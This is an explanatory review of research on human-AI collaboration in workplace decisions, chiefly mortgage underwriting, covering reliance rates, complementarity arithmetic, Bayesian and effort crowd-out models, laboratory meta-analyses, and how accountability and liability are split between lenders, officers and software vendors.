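# Human–AI collaboration in decisions at work: effects on accuracy and who stays responsible

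## What AI assistance with decisions is, and what responsibility means here

In human–AI collaboration on decisions, an AI system advises a person, who then decides. Organisations use it in lending, investment advice, customer service, medicine, hiring and software development. Researchers and regulators mainly ask whether it makes decisions more accurate, and who is responsible when a person relies on advice that turns out to be wrong.

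In US mortgage lending, for example, a loan officer enters an applicant's income, debts and savings into Desktop Underwriter, a program supplied by Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The program estimates the risk that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments and returns a recommendation, such as "Approve/Eligible". The lender still has to approve or decline the loan. In *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), Fannie Mae tells lenders to use "prudent underwriting judgment" and to look for damaging information that the program did not analyse. If the credit report lists a foreclosure that the program missed, the lender has to catch it. The program can also return "Refer with Caution", which, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), marks a loan with a greater risk of serious delinquency than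 those it recommends for approval.

The recommendation is an example of *AI advice*, which is any output of an AI system (a score, a recommendation, a draft reply) that a person receives before deciding. The officer has the *final say*, which is the authority to accept, change or reject the advice before it takes effect. An *override* is a decision that departs from the advice. A *copilot* is an AI system that offers advice during a task while a person keeps the final say. Desktop Underwriter is a much narrower tool than the language models that now advise people at work, but the arrangement is the same.

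One reason often given for keeping the loan officer is *soft information*, knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as what a borrower says in an interview. In the lending scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the officer weighs circumstances like a recent job change or a temporary hardship, which a model may treat only as risk.

### Ways to divide the work

The mortgage officer can see the file and the advice together. A bank could instead ask the officer to judge the file first, then show the advice and let the officer revise that judgment. Judging first gives the officer something to compare the advice with, though people may then cling to their first guess. Showing the advice at the start saves time but can lead to *effort crowd-out*, where people do less of their own checking or information-gathering.

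Researchers have studied both orders, with the advice coming either before or after the person's own judgment. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023, sorted 131 sequences of interaction. In 67 of them the advice came with the task, in 28 it followed the person's own judgment, and in 25 the person had to ask for help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked only at studies that measured whether people follow the right advice and reject the wrong, and 20 of those 22 studies asked for the person's judgment first. They did so because without a recorded first judgment, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the person's mind. Many workplaces never record one, so most employees may work under a different arrangement from the one researchers have measured best.

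A copilot can also write a draft. A customer service agent receives a proposed reply and sends it, edits it or throws it away; a programmer does the same with proposed code. The agent can therefore override only part of a draft, for example by fixing one wrong date and keeping the rest. Accepting a draft takes a click, while rewriting it takes minutes.

Under *selective automation*, the AI decides the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. A bank might let software approve the clear applications and send the doubtful ones to an officer. This works only if people are good at deciding the doubtful cases, which they may not be, and if the software's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a related design in which a lender sees a warning flag on uncertain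 predictions and then decides. The lender may approve an applicant whom the model scored badly for lack of data on similar people. The lender may also accept an uncertain denial, leaving any bias in the model uncorrected, or turn an uncertain approval into a denial. The paper presents the last outcome as the most troubling, because such overrides may track characteristics that discrimination law protects, and the applicant would have been approved with no human involved.

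In the most autonomous arrangements, the AI acts and a person supervises. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) describes this as an emerging pattern for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The supervisor can step in or stop the system but does not approve each action beforehand.

A decision that a person makes with AI advice can be largely automated in practice. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, classes a bank employee's decision based on an AI credit assessment as "partly automatic". He warns that people often rubber-stamp such assessments because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. For example, a loan officer with two minutes per file formally has the final say, but the software makes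 most of the decisions.

### What counts as an improvement

*Augmentation* means that the advised person does better than the same person without AI. *Complementarity* is harder to reach: the advised person does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state it as a condition on errors,

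L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) },

where each L measures the errors made on the same set of cases. Suppose that an officer alone gets 80% of applications right, the software alone 90%, and the officer with the software 88%. The bank has augmentation without complementarity, and on accuracy alone it would do better to leave the officer out. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "automation" for situations in which the AI should replace the human decision outright, and "impairment" for those in which its assistance makes human decisions worse.

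Authors use these terms differently. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use "complementarity" for any case in which the person does better than the AI alone. By that test, an expert whose accuracy falls from 95% to 92% after receiving advice from a 90% accurate system has achieved complementarity, even though the expert did better without the advice. The stricter definition excludes such cases.

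Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity summarises past cases with known outcomes, so a loan officer cannot use it to decide whether to trust the recommendation on the screen. In lending, even the past outcomes are only partly known, because nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

*Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, means following AI advice that is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose the software wrongly recommends approving a loan that the officer would have approved anyway. The officer has followed wrong advice, but it didn't change the decision. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional way of counting treats this as over-reliance, while a newer one, introduced in 2023, leaves it out. The definition above includes such cases, so a rate of over-reliance does not measure how many errors the AI caused.

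### The arithmetic of a yes/no decision

For decisions with two possible answers, one identity connects this behaviour to accuracy:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that the person follows, and c is the share of wrong advice that the person corrects. A person ends up right only by following right advice or correcting wrong advice, and the two terms are the shares of decisions where each happens. Under-reliance is 1 − a and over-reliance is 1 − c. The identity follows from how Schoeffer and colleagues sort every decision, by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it.

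Take software that is right 90% of the time, and an officer who follows 95% of its right advice and corrects 30% of its wrong advice. Then

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.855 + 0.030 = 0.885.

The officer reaches 88.5%, below the software's own 90%. Per 1,000 applications it looks like this:

| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900) | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions |
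| Advice wrong (100) | 70 wrong decisions | 30 right decisions |

This officer is not careless. The officer accepts nearly all the good advice and catches almost a third of the software's mistakes. But right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so even a small habit of rejecting it is expensive: 45 new errors against 30 repaired ones. A person beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. The break-even point is

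c = p(1 − a) / (1 − p) = 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.45,

so this officer would have to correct 45% of the software's errors merely to draw level.

The share of errors the officer must correct to break even rises quickly as the software improves. If the officer still rejects 5% of right advice and the software is right 95% of the time, the officer must correct 95% of its errors to break even. If the software is slightly more accurate than that, even correcting every error is not enough, because the officer rejects more right advice than there are errors to correct. As the AI improves, the officer therefore needs to override it less often and choose better when to do so.

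Schoeffer and colleagues show mathematically that a person working with a 90% accurate AI has to follow more than 80% of its advice to have any chance of being more accurate than the AI alone. They also show that a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so overrides both at the same rate, is never more accurate than the AI on average.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, so that figure does not measure the model's ability. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of the right advice and corrected 43.8% of the wrong advice, for an overall accuracy of 0.75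 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%. Others also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. They reached 66.9% because they agreed with the AI more often, following more of the right advice (77.4%) but correcting less of the wrong advice (35.4%). Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice. This is consistent with 106 earlier experiments, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Since every participant received advice, the experiment cannot show whether the advice improved on unaided judgment.

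The identity gives every error the same weight, although some errors matter more to a bank than others. A loan that defaults costs the lender money, while a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant. An officer who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth having if the overrides prevent the most harmful errors, but the bank would have to check its own records to see whether they do.

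### Final say, accountability and liability

When people say the officer is "responsible" for the loan, they may mean that the officer had the final say. They may instead mean *accountability*, the duty to explain a decision and bear consequences within an organisation or before a regulator, or *liability*, the legal duty to compensate or be penalised for harm. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles, similarly distinguishes accountability, which concerns explaining the reasons for decisions and acting to improve on bad outcomes, from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences.

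These can fall on different parties. Suppose faulty software scores an applicant as high risk, the officer follows it, and the refusal turns out to be unlawful discrimination. The officer had the final say and has to explain the decision to the bank's managers. The bank has to explain itself to its regulator and may have to pay the penalty. The software vendor made no decision about this applicant, but its contract with the bank may require it to cover part of the loss.

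Fannie Mae's rules show such a split in practice. Fannie Mae supplies the software, but the lender decides on the loan and bears "sole responsibility" for complying with the law. A lender that sells a mortgage normally guarantees to the buyer that the loan meets the buyer's requirements. Under Fannie Mae's *A2-2-04, Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026), a final recommendation of "Approve/Eligible" brings a limited waiver, and the lender no longer has to guarantee the borrower's creditworthiness. The software's output therefore shifts part of the lender's contractual liability, although the lender still makes the final decision. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a lender that finds contradictory information must investigate it or set the recommendation aside, and the waiver then lapses, so the lender carries the risk again in the cases where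 it has to use its own judgment.

*Human oversight*, loosely called a "human in the loop", is a requirement that a person can understand, monitor and override an AI system. Some laws impose it. It gives someone the final say, but it does not determine who bears the consequences of a mistake or guarantee that the person will use that power. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that decision-makers may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Researchers who study accuracy usually assume that the person stays accountable for the final decision, without testing how that accountability affects behaviour.

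### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from given values of p, a and c, but it cannot supply those values. Laboratory experiments isolate causes but lose some realism. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people and 7 only simulated the AI. Trials with doctors or recruiters test people who know the work, but often on prepared cases. Field experiments and company records cover decisions with real stakes, though a firm may see sales or repayments without learning whether each decision was right. Surveys record what people say they do with advice. Mock juries show whom people blame, and court cases show who paid in the few disputes that reached a judgment. Legal rules set out duties but don't show whether anyone meets them. Findings on accuracy also become outdated, because p is specific to the model that the researchers tested. The values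 of a and c may change with p, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on strong systems and under-rely on weak ones.

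## Theory: when advice from an AI should improve a decision

More information never makes an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. Suppose a loan officer knows how often applicants default, how reliable the AI is, and how its errors relate to the officer's own. The officer can then give its advice the right weight, which may be none. The advice will still make some individual decisions worse, but over many loans the officer will do at least as well as without it. So if advice makes real decisions worse on average, people must be misreading it, or lack the knowledge to weigh it, or have stopped doing something useful since they began receiving it, and theorists have modelled all three possibilities.

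### What advice is worth to someone who already knows something

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of a signal S as the most that it could reduce expected loss:

v(S) = min over d of E[L(Y, d)] − min over δ of E[L(Y, δ(S))]

Y is the truth (whether the borrower will repay), d is a decision, L is the loss from that decision given the truth, and δ is a rule that turns the signal into a decision. The first term is the expected loss of someone who knows only the base rate, and the second is the expected loss of someone who uses the signal perfectly. The value can't be negative, because a perfect user can ignore the signal.

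The officer already has some information, H. What matters is how much the AI's advice, A, adds to it:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This marginal value can be very different from v(A), the value of the advice on its own. Suppose half of all applicants default and every wrong decision costs 1. An officer is right on 90% of the clear files and 60% of the doubtful ones, and there are equally many of each, so the officer is right 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so v(H) is 0.25. The bank can buy one of two programs:

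- Program 1 reads the same file and always reaches the officer's own assessment. It is right 75% of the time, so v(A) is 0.25, but v(A | H) is zero.
- Program 2 analyses bank transactions that the officer never sees. It is right 70% of the time on clear and doubtful files alike, and its errors are unrelated to the officer's. Here v(A) is only 0.20. But an officer who follows it on the doubtful files and ignores it on the clear ones is right on (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of files, so v(A | H) is 0.05.

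The less accurate program is the better adviser. A bank that chose between them by testing each program alone would buy the wrong one.

Advice from an AI can also be worth more when combined with a person's own judgment than alone. In a medical example from the same paper, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI use separate evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. Either flag alone raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two flags together raise it to 83.1%.

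In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much useful information an AI's output adds to people's own decisions. They predict outcomes from people's recorded decisions alone, then calculate how much the best possible decisions improve when the AI's output is added. In their online experiment, the AI with more of this complementary information improved people's performance more.

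The same gap appears when a person hands over the whole decision without reviewing the result. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, give the example of an AI agent that books flights. If users always book their business travel themselves, the agent's accuracy on business trips doesn't help them, and the designer should make it better at personal travel even if that makes it worse at business travel. They prove that the best agent for such a team can outperform the best standalone agent by an arbitrarily large margin when each is used in the team.

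### Counting the same evidence twice

Using advice well requires knowing where it came from. Suppose that repayment and default are equally likely before a loan officer sees any evidence. The credit file favours default 3 to 1, meaning that such a file is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay. The interview favours repayment 4 to 1. The odds of default are then 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the bank refuses only loans that are more likely than not to default, the officer should approve this one.

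Now the software returns a score that also favours default 3 to 1. It computed the score from the same credit file, so the officer has learned nothing new and should stay at 43%. An officer who treats the score as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 3 × 3/4 = 9/4, which is a 69% chance of default (9/13), and refuses the loan. The officer's only mistake is counting the credit file twice, since the software worked correctly and the officer read the file and judged the interview correctly.

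Economists call this error *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out its consequences by treating knowledge as a collection of cues, such as a missed payment or a new job. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. In the loan example it is 1. The model concerns estimates of a quantity, with squared error as the loss, and it measures knowledge by its precision (the inverse of the variance of its error). Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's own and τ_A for the AI's. The expected loss of a person who neglects the overlap is

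1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the loss the person would have if the two sources were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap. When the AI is very weak, the penalty outweighs the benefit if λ is above one half, meaning that the AI mostly repeats what the person knows.

As the AI improves, one of three patterns can follow, depending on the overlap. The table applies the paper's formulas with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, so an AI precision of 1 means that the AI's information is as precise as the person's.

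| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps, and the pair stays ahead until the AI is well above the person's level. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm, a better one helps, and the pair is best only within a narrow range of AI levels. With high overlap (above 0.75 in this case), the pair is never best, and the employer should switch straight from the person to the AI once the AI passes the person's level.

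The overlap between the cues an AI uses and those people use changes when the AI gets a new kind of data or when people start to look at different things. An employer can't count on a better model to reduce it, because a model that extracts more cues from the same data picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportions as before. The paper therefore recommends training AI to predict what people miss.

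Another remedy is to show people fewer facts. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that picks out a few facts about each case and leaves the judgment to the person. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, a reader who took the facts at face value did better with ten well-chosen facts than with all 43. Extra facts can mislead such a reader more than they inform.

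Distrust also protects people who double-count. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the model for yes/no decisions and adds a weight that the person puts on the advice, where 1 is full trust. In the loan example, an officer who gave the score a quarter of its full weight would put the chance of default just under 50% and approve the loan. The officer would still be counting the file twice, but the second count would matter less. Distrust does harm when the AI is strong and has information the person lacks, because the person then makes too little use of good advice.

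Kong and colleagues found that second problem in 2,199 answers by 315 online workers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, yet they gave the AI's responses only about 29% of the weight they should have. With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that the model scored alone. With Llama, their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the model's alone.

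The data show that workers did not ignore overlap completely. But the estimated overlap was tiny, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so double-counting could hardly have reduced accuracy much. We can infer little from this result about a credit score computed from a file that the officer has just read. It suggests that correlation neglect is not the problem in many question-answering tasks, where people mostly need to give more weight to a strong model's answers. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer, the worker's or the AI's, was more likely to be right. For GPT-4o, the rule raised accuracy to 87.7%. For Llama, it was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad.

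### When good advice leads to less checking

In the models so far, the person's knowledge is fixed. In practice, an officer has to gather it by phoning the employer or reading the bank statements, and may not bother if the software usually has the answer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this crowding out of effort in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

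In a simple version of their model, the AI resolves a file (finds the right decision) with probability E. The officer resolves it with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The bank and the officer want the same decisions, but the effort burdens only the officer. Checking makes a difference only if the AI has failed to resolve the file, so the benefit of checking is proportional to 1 − E. Suppose the officer gains 1 from each resolved file and loses 0.625e² to effort. The officer then chooses e = 0.8(1 − E), and together they resolve a share E + (1 − E)e of the files.

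| AI resolves | Officer resolves | Resolved by at least one | The same, if the officer checks only after the AI has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% | 98% |

An AI that resolves half the files lowers the joint result from 80% to 70%, because the officer puts in half as much effort. The AI has to resolve 75% of the files to make up for the checking it displaced. Below that level, the bank would do better with a worse adviser, or one that gives a definite answer less often. The officer's choice to check less is reasonable, since the saved effort is worth more to the officer than the lost decisions, but it leaves the bank worse off.

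Athey and colleagues also allow the bank and the officer to want different things. Giving the AI the final say then reduces effort further, because the officer's findings count only when the AI has none. If effort responds strongly enough, the employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. It may even prefer a biased AI whose choices the officer dislikes, since the officer will then work harder to avoid them. This is a striking recommendation, and it depends on several assumptions:

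- The employer can decide who has the final say but cannot pay for effort or monitor it.
- The officer knows how reliable the AI is in general, but chooses how hard to work before learning whether it has resolved this particular file.
- Whoever investigates a file learns either everything or nothing, and can prove what they found.
- Effort falls steeply as the AI improves. With the cost function used here, better AI can lower the joint result only if the officer would resolve more than half the files unaided.

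The assumption about timing matters most. In the last column of the table, the officer and the AI are the same, but the officer sees whether the AI has resolved a file before deciding how much effort to spend on it. The officer then puts full effort into the unresolved files, and a better AI always helps. This requires an AI that can identify which files it has resolved. If it gives a confident answer to every file, the officer must again decide how much to check based on the AI's general reputation.

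*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a rational person who receives advice and then decides how much more to find out. If there are only two possible truths, such as "will repay" and "will default", advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even if the person checks less because of it. This holds for any payoffs and for a broad class of costs of gathering information.

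That guarantee fails when there are three possible truths. In one example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and the other 60% lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs costly tests, and the decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. An AI then identifies the severe cases without error. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, because the chance of finding a mild case no longer justifies the cost. The mildly ill go untreated, and the average value falls by about 18%, to 0.300.

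Good advice therefore need not crowd out effort. Crowd-out is most plausible where people settle into a general level of care, as a recruiter might with a screening tool (researchers have tested recruiters for this), or where people get advice on one question and stop asking a different one.

### Why good confidence estimates are not enough

Even when the officer works hard and both the officer and the software are calibrated, a sensible rule for combining their forecasts, such as taking the average, is not guaranteed to be safe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

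Their theorem concerns yes/no classification, with accuracy as the goal. A *collaboration strategy* is any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes or a no. They call a strategy *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always adopts the classification of one particular party, whatever the others think. There are two exceptions. When that party is at exactly 50%, the strategy may give either answer, provided it is always the same one. When any party is completely certain (0% or 100%), the strategy may do anything. The theorem is: *every reliable collaboration strategy is non-collaborative.*

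Following the recipe in their proof gives a small example with 64 loans:

| Loans | Officer's chance of repayment | Software's chance of repayment | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 65% | default |
| 27 | 90% | 100% | 95% | repaid |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | repaid |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 65% | default |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | 95% | repaid |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | repaid |

Of the 30 loans the officer gives a 90% chance of repayment, 27 are repaid, as are two of the five given a 40% chance. So the officer is perfectly calibrated, and by symmetry so is the software. Each alone classifies 59 of the 64 loans correctly. Averaging their estimates gets 58 right, because it approves all six loans that default.

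Once the other party's forecast is known, 90% is no longer the right probability for a loan that one party puts at 90%. The loans that the officer puts at 90% and the software at 40% all default. Neither party could know this from its own record, but a bank that had kept both forecasts and the outcomes would see the pattern and predict all 64 correctly. The theorem is therefore consistent with the ideal reasoner, who is assumed to know how the two sets of errors relate.

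The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so averaging may still do well on most real loan books. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is safe in their sense if the goal is a small squared error in the forecast rather than a correct yes or no. But the theorem does rule out confidence in a rule that nobody has tested on the two parties together.

Some kinds of extra knowledge get around this limit. If one party is certain and calibrated, the other can safely defer to it. In the example, an officer who defers only when the software is 100% confident gets 61 loans right. Tennis officials do something similar when they leave line calls to a machine. Combining the parties' judgments can also be shown to help if their errors are independent, but an employer can rarely assume independence when the officer and the software were trained on similar material.

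The most practical way around this problem is to use data on the person's decisions, the AI's decisions and the outcomes. *Learning to defer* uses such data to train a system that decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. In simple selective automation, the AI passes on the cases in which it is unsure. In learning to defer, the choice also depends on whether the person is likely to do better. If the software is 70% sure about a type of loan on which officers are right 60% of the time, it should keep the case. Standard versions send the case without the AI's own assessment. They also assume that people will decide as they did in the training data, which may not be true of officers who now receive only the hard cases. A related approach measures how often people decide correctly at each level of AI confidence, without modelling their behaviour.

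With a new model or a new task, such data don't exist yet. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows only that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth. That person can use the advice in a way that is guaranteed to help if the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If both tend to err in the same direction, a guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person, in proportion to how much their errors have in common.

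Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, models from 2025. On questions about future events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the safe way of combining the forecasts gave no improvement over human forecasts that had been statistically corrected. On the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the gain was slight. Prompts that asked for a different way of thinking made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Stronger models will make fewer errors, but their remaining errors won't necessarily differ from people's.

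### If the AI improves and people's use of it does not

An ideal user working with an AI does at least as well as the AI alone, and the AI becomes a better adviser as it grows more capable, provided its overlap with the user stays the same. For a user who neglects overlap, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts that a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone, because mishandling its advice eventually loses more accuracy than the user's own knowledge adds. Similarly, a user who rejects correct advice at a fixed rate loses more correct answers as the AI improves.

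Kong and colleagues' data fit this prediction. Workers treated the strong and weak models nearly the same way, and about 93% of the difference in how much the two models helped came from the models' capability. Workers with AI advice did worse than the model alone only when the model was the strong one. Models in late 2026 are far better than GPT-4o, so if people still discount advice as heavily, the gap on such questions should now be wider.

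In some jobs, however, an AI may never become "sufficiently capable". The threshold in the model is never below the person's own level of knowledge, so the AI can't reach it if an officer learns more from interviews and local contacts than the AI could learn from all the data it can ever see. The case for keeping the officer then depends on how much soft information the officer has, which is a factual question that the theory can't settle.

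The models also hold fixed some things that employers can change, such as people's experience with a system and their incentives. People may learn from repeated use when to trust a system, especially if they find out how their decisions turned out. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which a bonus aimed at the cases where human input was most valuable made people and AI more accurate together, while a uniform bonus could misdirect effort and lower accuracy.

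None of these models includes blame. Suppose a loan officer thinks the software's advice is 60% likely to be wrong, and expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding it as for wrongly following it. The expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following the advice and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding it. An officer who wants to minimize blame will therefore follow the advice, even after correctly judging that it is probably wrong.

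## Laboratory experiments on accuracy and on the design of advice

In a typical laboratory experiment on AI advice, people judge a series of short cases with known answers, such as hotel reviews that may be fake. Researchers compare the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They can also change one feature of the advice at a time to see whether it affects accuracy.

### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

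Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported all three scores. The experiments come from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, and they yielded 370 separate comparisons. Some measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted every comparison to a common unit, Hedges' g:

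g = J × (average score with AI − average score of the baseline) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary, and J is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that people with AI scored about 2.3 points below the baseline.

| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
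|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

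On average, people working with AI were more accurate than people alone (augmentation), but not more accurate than the better of the person or the AI working alone (complementarity). The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two. The results also vary between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system.

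Participants in decision tasks chose among fixed options, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, gives diagnosing medical cases and forecasting demand as examples of deciding, and summarising posts and answering questions in a chat as examples of creating. The positive result for creation comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that people can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The creation result is weak support for copilots that draft replies or code. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance,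 too few to show whether that helps.

Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone made a large difference to how well they did together. One research team in the sample used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

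The bird result requires some of this skill, because a participant who chose at random between their own answer and the AI's would have scored between 73% and 81%. The review result can be explained without it, since a participant would score 69% by taking the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases and their own in the rest.

All the systems in these experiments predate the language models that people use at work in 2026, so the sizes of the effects may be out of date. Adding a person reduced accuracy on tasks where the AI alone was better than the person alone. That finding is still a warning, because AI will be better than people at more tasks as it improves.

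### Most participants never learned whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had very little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

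Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone, people working with AI had an effect size (g) of +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither differed clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations, g was +0.30 with feedback (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones tend to accompany wrong answers.

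The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the papers that offered feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues first posted the analysis in December 2025, and their August 2026 revision still calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. A loan officer may wait years to see a default, so this kind of learning is much harder in lending than for a customer service agent who sees at once whether a reply solved the problem.

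### Explanations, first judgments and broken-down advice

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people working with AI performed compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Mishra and colleagues, who reviewed the earlier experiments, report that explanations tend to make people follow advice more often whether it is right or wrong, although researchers had hoped for years that explanations would let people spot bad advice. Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, discourages people from accepting advice without thought, for instance by requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that it reduces over-reliance, but it takes people more effort.

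In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues broke the advice down by source. Participants who saw only an overall verdict, without an explanation, were 61.8% accurate. Accuracy was 63.1% when they also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, and 63.9% when they saw only the overall verdict but with an explanation. Participants who saw all three verdicts with explanations were 66.9% accurate. Averaged over the four groups, the effect of explanations was statistically significant. The breakdown raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

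The researchers expected the breakdown to help most when the photographs and the specifications pointed in different directions, since the conflict might prompt a closer look. It made almost no difference in those cases. It changed behaviour when the two verdicts agreed:

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice corrected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
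| Verdicts conflict: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: wrong advice corrected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

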